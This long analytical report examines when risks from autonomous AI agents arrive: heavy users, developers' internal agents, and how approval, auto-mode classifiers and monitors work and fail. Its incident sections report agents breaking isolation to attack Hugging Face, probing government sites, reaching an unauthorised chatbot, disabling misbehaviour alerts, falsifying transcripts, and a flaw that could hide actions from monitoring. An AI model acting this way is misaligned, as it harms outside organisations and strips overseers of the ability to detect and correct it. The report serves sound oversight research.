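Growth at this pace cannot last long. ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report of company figures that Bloomberg obtained. Ten million agent users doubling every 2.2 months would reach 100 million in about seven months and 1.2 billion in about 15. User growth therefore has to slow by the end of 2027 at the latest. If the number of users and exposure both doubled only once a year, a tenfold safety improvement would offset more than three years of growth.

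Exposure need not slow when growth in the number of users does, because one person can run any number of agents. OpenAI has also begun to offer more people a way to use agents as heavy users do. Sostav reports that it was opening Dots, an agent that carries out tasks by itself with a computer and connected apps, to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, a standard paid plan. If many of them leave Dots to work alone, the total number of unattended actions could rise steeply, even if none of them ever matches the engineer with 71 hours of agent work a day.

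### Skilled users who mostly write code

One objection to this view is that heavy users are the wrong people to worry about. They tend to be professionals who know what agents get wrong, and they mostly use agents for programming, where tests catch many mistakes and version control can restore earlier versions of files.

Some evidence supports the point about skill. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, which suggests that they watch for trouble instead of clicking through prompts. OpenAI writes that frontier firms set clear rules for where agents may operate, what they can see and how people review risky decisions, but it gives no figures.

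However, skill would have to make a very large difference to change the result. In the invented example, each heavy user's agents take a hundred times as many actions as an ordinary user's. Even if skill made their unattended actions as safe as approved ones, these 1 per cent of users would still produce half the expected harm. To bring their share down to 10 per cent, each of their actions would have to be about nine times safer than an ordinary user's approved action. Going by Anthropic's experiment, good automatic review might achieve that, but attention alone could not, because nobody can closely check 2,000 actions a day.

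Expertise is also becoming less common among heavy agent users. By OpenAI's count, the number of non-developers using Codex has grown 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations since August 2025. Among business customers, weekly users in legal departments grew 108-fold after February 2026, compared with 5-fold for engineers. These multiples start from very small numbers, and developers remain the largest group. But more than a quarter of the Codex work by OpenAI's own business staff was engineering or coding. A recruiter whose agent writes a script to move candidate records may be unable to tell whether the script is safe.

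The point about code describes current use correctly. OpenAI reports that coding and "system or agent operations" make up nearly 75 per cent of the messages its business customers send to agents, and Johnston and colleagues found that software work was the largest category in all three populations. This is reassuring about the kind of accident a hospital or a payments office might suffer, because a broken program on a developer's laptop harms few people.

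But "code" covers work with very different stakes. In the organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied, Codex was used most for engineering operations, which they count separately from writing code. About 11 per cent of Codex users in those organisations were in the group whose job is to keep software services running, compared with 5 per cent of individual users. An error in a live service can reach its customers within minutes. Replit's coding assistant was doing software work when it deleted a production database.

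Code also matters more for misuse and loss of oversight than for ordinary accidents. An agent that breaks into another company or copies itself to a new server does so by writing and running code, and coding agents usually have a command line and often a network connection. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no access to payments or patient records. For misuse, the argument from skill even supports the opposite conclusion, because a competent criminal with hundreds of unattended agents is also a skilled heavy user who mostly writes code.

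Concentration makes heavy use easier to monitor, since a company that hosts agents can watch 10,000 accounts far more closely than a million. The company can already see from its logs which accounts run through the night, and it could require automatic review above a certain number of unattended hours, which would leave nearly all customers unaffected. This would not cover people who run openly available models on their own machines, since no host keeps their logs. The company would also have to apply the same limits to its own staff, who are the heaviest users in the Codex data.

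## The view that AI developers' own agents come first

AI developers' staff use agents heavily and work with new models before anyone else can. Their agents also often have access to the systems that train and monitor those models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. People who think internal deployment determines when agentic risks arrive expect loss of oversight to appear there first, however slowly hospitals and law firms adopt agents. Their main evidence is a series of incidents in 2026.

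### Why developers may lead

By 20 July 2026 OpenAI was running training experiments on its Astra class of models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use agents. Customers could not use GPT-6 Astra until 3 September, so for at least six weeks any trouble that Astra agents caused could only have started inside OpenAI.

An unreleased model may also run without the safeguards that its public version will have. When OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills in July, it left off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, according to *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, The Next Web's report on a letter from state attorneys general. Testers have a good reason to do this, because a test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers, but it makes the model most dangerous at the stage when its developer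 understands it least.

Cost restricts AI developers' use of agents less than their customers' use, because a developer can let its staff use agents without limits, as OpenAI does.

AI developers also tend to give their own agents broad permissions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer handed the problem to Claude, giving it a few lines of text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. Few agents at ordinary firms have access to anything as important to the firm as that cluster is to Anthropic.

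Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. An agent working under an employee's login could presumably see them too. Such broad access also makes misuse easier. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, and a court filing accuses him of using an employee AI tool to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

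### How much work agents do inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday, roughly the same as one agent running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total human working time. The ratio measures only time, which can include a whole night spent on something that fails. It therefore doesn't show that agents did the work of three additional researchers, though *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) observes that it may sound that way.

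The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The October median was about $2,400, so median use roughly quadrupled in two months if OpenAI counted it the same way both times.

People still steer much of this work. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figure does not show how closely people were watching, since a researcher who never intervened may have followed every step or not watched at all. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As agents improve, people have less reason to check their work. Checking less is sensible for ordinary bugs but dangerous if an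 agent does something its user would never think to look for.

OpenAI's researchers now use agents more for technical help and for monitoring experiments, though high-level planning remains a tiny part of what the agents write. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. This probably saves time, but it also means that fewer colleagues see what an agent has been doing to an experiment.

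Anthropic published comparable figures in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3 an agent does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

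In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. People couldn't follow them all, so Anthropic relies on software. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for another automatic review. People look at about 50 of the flagged records, or one in 2,000.

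The number of blocked decisions does not show how many harmful actions got past the monitor. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If the internal monitor missed the same share, and all 21,000 decisions it blocked in August were dangerous, about 2,600 dangerous actions would have gone through that month (21,000 × 11/89). The true number is probably much lower, because monitors also block harmless actions. Settling it would require estimating the monitor's misses directly.

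Anthropic and OpenAI both measured themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

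Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true effect to be somewhat smaller. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of an earlier survey of model use, which Anthropic had included in its February risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. As with the Codex data, the plain counts are more reliable.

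### The incidents of 2026

The largest known incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given an impossible task.

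Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although they report that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. There was so much material that they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they call these agents often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small falsifications by the agents. Their account is still the best outside evidence on any of these incidents, but the counts are approximate.

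California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it missed an earlier warning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), he claims that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents searching for weaknesses in the test environment, and that OpenAI assumed this was part of the evaluation. He also claims that the attack involved 17,600 actions between 9 and 16 July, a longer period than OpenAI reported, and occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. No court has yet tested these claims.

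Other developers besides OpenAI have reported break-ins by their own AI systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also admitted that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

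More cases involving OpenAI's agents came out in September. Early in the month, evidence emerged that a different group of agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September, the company said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one incident, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Neither agency found any sign of harm to its data or systems.

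OpenAI caught another case while it was happening. On 20 September, an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it reached an outside chatbot it was not authorised to use. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Staff had expected an automatic stop to end the run and were confused when it did not. The model did little damage, if any. The delay matters more for loss of oversight, because OpenAI knew about the problem almost at once and still took hours to stop it.

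By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company was then analysing about 50 petabytes of data to find the full extent of the activity, and Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had identified, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Some of the notices concerned models that had used internet access in unintended ways or without the right restrictions, so not every notice means a break-in.

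On 21 October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in its internal system for reporting misbehaving models. Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026) mentions this only briefly, but the tampering may be more informative about later risks than the wiki or the government websites, because an agent that disables an alert also makes the next incident harder to find.

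California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The state says the company admitted this number but had made only 27 of the incidents public. The complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major developer has identified the same problem and that the state appeared to be singling his company out. If he is right about the other developers, the public record understates their incidents too.

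### The pauses

OpenAI has stopped training twice because of its agents. On 20 July, it shut down the service that ran its training environments after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. On 7 August, OpenAI confined the Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

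OpenAI reported that in the following week the graphics processors (GPUs) it assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The other models must therefore have started with nearly three times Astra's allocation (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9), so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restrictions limited one model but hardly reduced the amount of training and experimenting. Whether they reduced risk depends on how much more dangerous Astra is than the models that took its place.

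OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, a few hours after the disclosure about government websites. Its updated incident report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October. Exame reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a start on the day of the escape, while California claims that it lasted only five.

OpenAI used the time to cut its training off from the internet and to have teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers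 it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In November OpenAI admitted four outside groups to its internal systems, and Anthropic plans something similar.

### What tests and training runs can show about timing elsewhere

Most of the known incidents began in a test or a training run, while the usage figures describe agents that researchers start for their own work. The 3.1 agent-workdays therefore do not explain the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents at once. The published evidence does not show that heavy internal use caused the serious internal incidents. The coding agents that disabled monitoring alerts come closest to showing a link, since coding is a large part of researchers' agent use.

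Conditions in the July evaluation were also very different from those in a payments office. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, removed the classifiers that would have stopped them, and used a model it described as highly persistent. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the interaction of several agents. The share of agents that joined the attack therefore does not apply to the bookkeeper's agent. The 700 attackers also recruited and directed one another, so an estimate of the incident rate should count them as closer to one incident than to 700.

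But some of those conditions occur in ordinary work. People often give agents impossible tasks, usually without realising it. The bookkeeper's agent with a €7,000 invoice and a €5,000 cap is in a similar position to an agent with a broken test, and it can also look for a way around the obstacle. Customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July evaluation. An employee might ask an agent to gather information, as the agents on government websites were doing, or to identify someone from a blog, as the September model was trying to do.

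The incidents also don't show how often ordinary firms have the same problem, because developers look for it much harder. OpenAI could search 50 petabytes of records after the break-in and found cases that had gone unnoticed for months, whereas a building firm keeps no comparable records. Developers' incidents may therefore be the first on record partly because developers keep the logs needed to find them.

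The view that AI developers' own agents come first fits loss of oversight much better than it fits accidents. Most of the earliest known cases of lost oversight, from ROME's cryptocurrency mining to the July attack, happened inside developers' own systems. Developers did not come first for accidents, because the Replit assistant that deleted a database was already in public use. For misuse, developers matter mainly as a target for thieves, because a fraudster needs only an ordinary subscription.

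If a model's harmful behaviour persists until release, outside users could encounter it soon after the developer does. OpenAI's experiments with Astra preceded its release by only weeks. Whether the behaviour persists depends on its cause. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced it, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Until someone investigates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company fixed the cause or only placed tighter restrictions on its agents.

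Internal incidents can also delay risks for others, because a developer that finds a problem and acts on it protects its customers. IANS mentions reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after tests. According to Reuters, the model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The worry is reasonable, because an agent that disables alerts or alters its own records leaves less evidence to learn from.

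Developers' own agents can affect when risks arrive without causing an incident. If they speed up AI research, more capable models reach everyone sooner. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree.

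Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power and people still choose which ones to run. OpenAI itself does not expect overall progress to keep up with its usage figures. But even a modest speed-up would give ordinary firms, including those that have not yet started using agents, less time to prepare for each new model.

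## How much access and freedom deployed agents are given

All three views depend on how freely people let agents act. Those who expect slow adoption usually assume that firms also supervise their agents closely, while the argument about the heaviest users depends on how many actions nobody watches. Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study is probably the most detailed public measurement of how much freedom people give agents. Anthropic has since changed how much Claude Code does by default without asking.

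### What Anthropic's usage data show

The study uses two sources. The first, Claude Code, is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see when the user stepped in, but nearly all of the work is programming. The second is the public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own products. It covers many more kinds of work, but the study can analyze only individual tool calls, because Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's requests into sessions.

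Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

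After mid-January the longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic doesn't know why but suggests two possible reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The growth in users could lower the cut-off for the longest 0.1 per cent of turns even if the heaviest users gave their agents as much freedom as before. If newcomers took as many turns as existing users but never long ones, the longest 0.1 per cent of all turns would be the longest 0.2 per cent of existing users' turns, which starts at a shorter length.

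As Claude Code users gained experience, they gradually moved from approving each step to letting the agent run and interrupting it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent.

Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons it lists for them. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Some of the corrections may have stopped dangerous actions. Interruptions are also rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average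 across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. At that rate, an experienced user interrupts about once every 110 actions.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when instructions are vague, but only if the model recognises that it should ask. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, uses a banking password it finds in an old email without asking permission.

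Of 998,481 tool calls made through the API, 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of calls overall, with 87 per cent on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. A transcript can contain a person's words even if that person is not directing the agent, as when an agent moderates a customer's post. In manual checks, the Claude model that sorted the calls was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

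The most important number for accidents would be how many irreversible calls had no person involved, which the headline figures do not include. About 8,000 calls in the sample appeared irreversible. If people were absent from those as often as from other calls, about 2,200 were both irreversible and unsupervised. The true number could be far lower, since firms have more reason to require approval for payments than for searches.

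Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. In the riskiest group, agents hid backdoors in software, though Anthropic suspects most of these calls were security tests. Anthropic leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so dangerous use by a handful of people would not show up. The data are therefore better evidence about ordinary accidents than about misuse.

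### How large the deployment overhang is

Anthropic's main evidence for a deployment overhang is that the longest turns lengthened steadily. If better models alone explained this growth, they should have jumped in length with each new release. The steady growth suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs, and that existing models could already have handled more. Anthropic also cites the falling number of interventions by its own staff.

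The steady growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Users may take days or weeks to move to a new model, and Anthropic plots a seven-day average, so the trend could hide some jumps. The comparison with METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 also exaggerates the gap, because the model fails half the time at that task length, and failures in METR's tests have no real consequences. A bookkeeper would not give an agent a weekly payment run if it failed half the time. Some of the overhang is therefore sensible caution, and that part should shrink only as agents become more reliable, which Rabanser and colleagues found is happening slowly.

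The rest can disappear quickly when a developer changes its product. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. He says only auto mode makes this possible. Anthropic chose the anecdote to promote the feature, but the seven-hour run was about nine times as long as the one-in-a-thousand turn from January.

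### Claude Code's new default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode in March as a preview, less than five months before it became the default.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and search code without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because version control can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a second Claude model. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons more slowly about whether the user authorised it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

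The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions.

In tests before the launch, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards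 for someone who checks every action carefully.

Few users seem to check agents' actions closely. In Anthropic's August figures, users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in its earlier account. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt; 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any script in languages such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

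These habits limit how much a new default can achieve. If a quarter of sessions run without checks, and people in the rest approve prompts as carelessly as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 90 of every 100 dangerous commands would go through. If everyone who now approves prompts moved to auto mode, and it missed 11 per cent, about 33 would still go through, 25 of them from the sessions without checks. Anthropic leaves a user's chosen default in place, although it may ask once whether they want to switch.

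Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is better evidence than a staged test because the work was real. But it doesn't cover unflagged sessions, and the comparison would mislead if the safety systems flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. Users at that time also chose auto mode themselves, so those who did may have differed from the rest in skill or in the work they did.

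The mode seems to matter less for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test auto mode, made 720 attempts against three Claude models using it, and none succeeded. Even with all checks bypassed, only 0.09 per cent of attempts on average succeeded against the latest Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded under Codex's automatic review and 19.03 per cent with full access. A firm's risk from prompt injection therefore depends heavily on which model it uses as well as on its approval setting.

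In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps, whose users include many people who do not write software. Anthropic's published tests of auto mode cover only Claude Code.

### How people decide when an agent asks

Researchers have measured how carefully people check agents in several ways, with very different results.

| Kind of evidence | What it counts | Result |
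|---|---|---|
| Survey of software practitioners | People who say they read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Claude Code usage data | Permission prompts that users reject | 3% |
| Experiment with paid testers | Dangerous commands that testers stopped | 13.6% |
| Experiment with people outside software | Actions beyond the task that participants blocked when asked about every action | 59.6% |

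The survey figure comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. A third of those asked about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approve requests by default. Some interviewees blamed deadlines. One said that, with a three-hour deadline, he tested the result and shipped it without reading anything. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect tiredness. An agent that learns from those approvals might wrongly start asking less often.

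The last row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks; examples were reading bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions a model referred to it. The third first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

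The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people who set them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who approved everything individually. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. In 24 of 56 cases where someone had earlier said the assistant should never do something, they approved it when asked.

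In the second group, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to a person, but people still approved 46 per cent of them. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by blocking the action and having the agent look for another way, instead of immediately asking a person. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a firm will learn little about whether its staff control their agents by asking if they feel in control.

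Yan's participants had no money or data of their own at stake, and some of the unwanted actions were harmless, such as ringing the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy for the assistant to do. Still, 59.6 per cent is far higher than the 13.6 per cent for Claude Code's paid testers, perhaps because Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what would happen and made at most 18 decisions. The paid testers saw technical commands, often after dozens of harmless ones.

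*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80, the user had switched on auto-approve, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These counts are not evidence that auto-approve is more dangerous than approving each action by hand, because nobody knows what share of all sessions used auto-approve.

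Better wording of requests cannot solve every case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent copies the supplier list into a shared folder in the morning, then asks in the afternoon to give an outside accountant access to that folder. Each step looks reasonable alone, and a reviewer would need to remember the first to see that the second leaks the list.

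### What usage data and surveys each miss

Usage data record what people do, which is often less cautious than what they say they would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7 per cent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have let it run any script, and an agent with that permission can usually read whatever its user can read, unless a sandbox prevents it. The survey respondents and the Claude Code users are different people, but many users have probably granted access that they believe they refused.

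Some of this confusion comes from the products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder during a session, short of uninstalling the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. A survey respondent could therefore describe her settings accurately and still be wrong about what her agent may do. Michael and Roesner could not examine the products' internal workings, and some of these faults may have been fixed since, because the products change often.

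Surveys can cover oversight that a model developer's usage data cannot show, such as whether a firm has decided who is responsible for an agent's mistakes or whether anyone reads the logs. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, published in January 2026. Only 21 per cent said their organisation had mature governance for agents, which Deloitte describes as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a full record of their actions. Yet 74 per cent expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027.

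Firms can improve their controls as they expand, and one with three agents that only read documents may not need a mature system. The figures therefore do not mean that about half of all firms will soon run agents without supervision. The leaders judged their own organisations, and Deloitte sells advice on governance, which gives it a reason to emphasise the gap. The survey is still useful because most of the leaders admitted a weakness despite having some incentive to deny it.

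Anthropic's data also leave out the agents that people supervise least. Its studies of Claude Code cover interactive sessions, but a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, such as when a script starts an agent every night. Anthropic cannot see agents that run on other developers' models. People install OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own computers and often give it access to their messages and files. Neither a single developer's data nor a survey of executives would capture this use well.

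### Whether less approval means less oversight

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would create work without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiments support the second claim. The paid testers let most dangerous commands through, so automatic review is better than people like them at preventing accidents of that kind.

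The first claim holds only if the user is present. Permission prompts require someone to be at the computer, but auto mode lets that person leave. Anthropic measured its interruption rates before auto mode existed, so those rates don't show whether users who have stopped approving actions still watch the agent. This hardly matters for a 45-second turn, but a seven-hour run can continue overnight, when nobody is there to intervene.

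Growth in use can also cancel out the gains from safer review. Based on Anthropic's experiment, activity would have to grow about eightfold before auto mode let through as many dangerous commands as people did, or about fivefold using the 17 per cent miss rate from real cases. At the rate Codex gained users in the first half of 2026, that growth would take five to seven months. Claude Code may grow more slowly, but auto mode also encourages people to run longer jobs.

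People pay attention when a decision is large enough to be worth it. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. They also make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A workable arrangement might be for people to approve the plan and inspect the result, while software checks each step.

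That would handle the bookkeeper's duplicate payment better than the stolen password, because her plan to pay this week's invoices is sound and the problem arises only when the agent meets the payment cap. Auto mode's rules block agents from searching for passwords they were not given, but a classifier could still mistake "pay everything due this week" for permission to raise the cap. Catching that mistake afterwards requires a record of what the agent did and someone to read it. Deloitte's survey suggests that most organisations do not yet have mature controls of that kind. For them, removing approval prompts probably reduces oversight of the unusual cases, even if it prevents more of the common accidents.

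## Whether agents are moving towards high-consequence actions

Acting without approval matters little when an agent reformats a spreadsheet but a great deal when it sends a payment. If agents are taking on more work like payments, the same oversight leaves more room for serious harm. *How are AI agents used?* is the largest public attempt to track whether they are. For the paper, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed the tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026.

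### How the study sorts tools

The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools. A server for the bookkeeper's bank might offer one tool that lists transactions and another that sends payments.

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added entries from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and used a Claude model to filter out documentation, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

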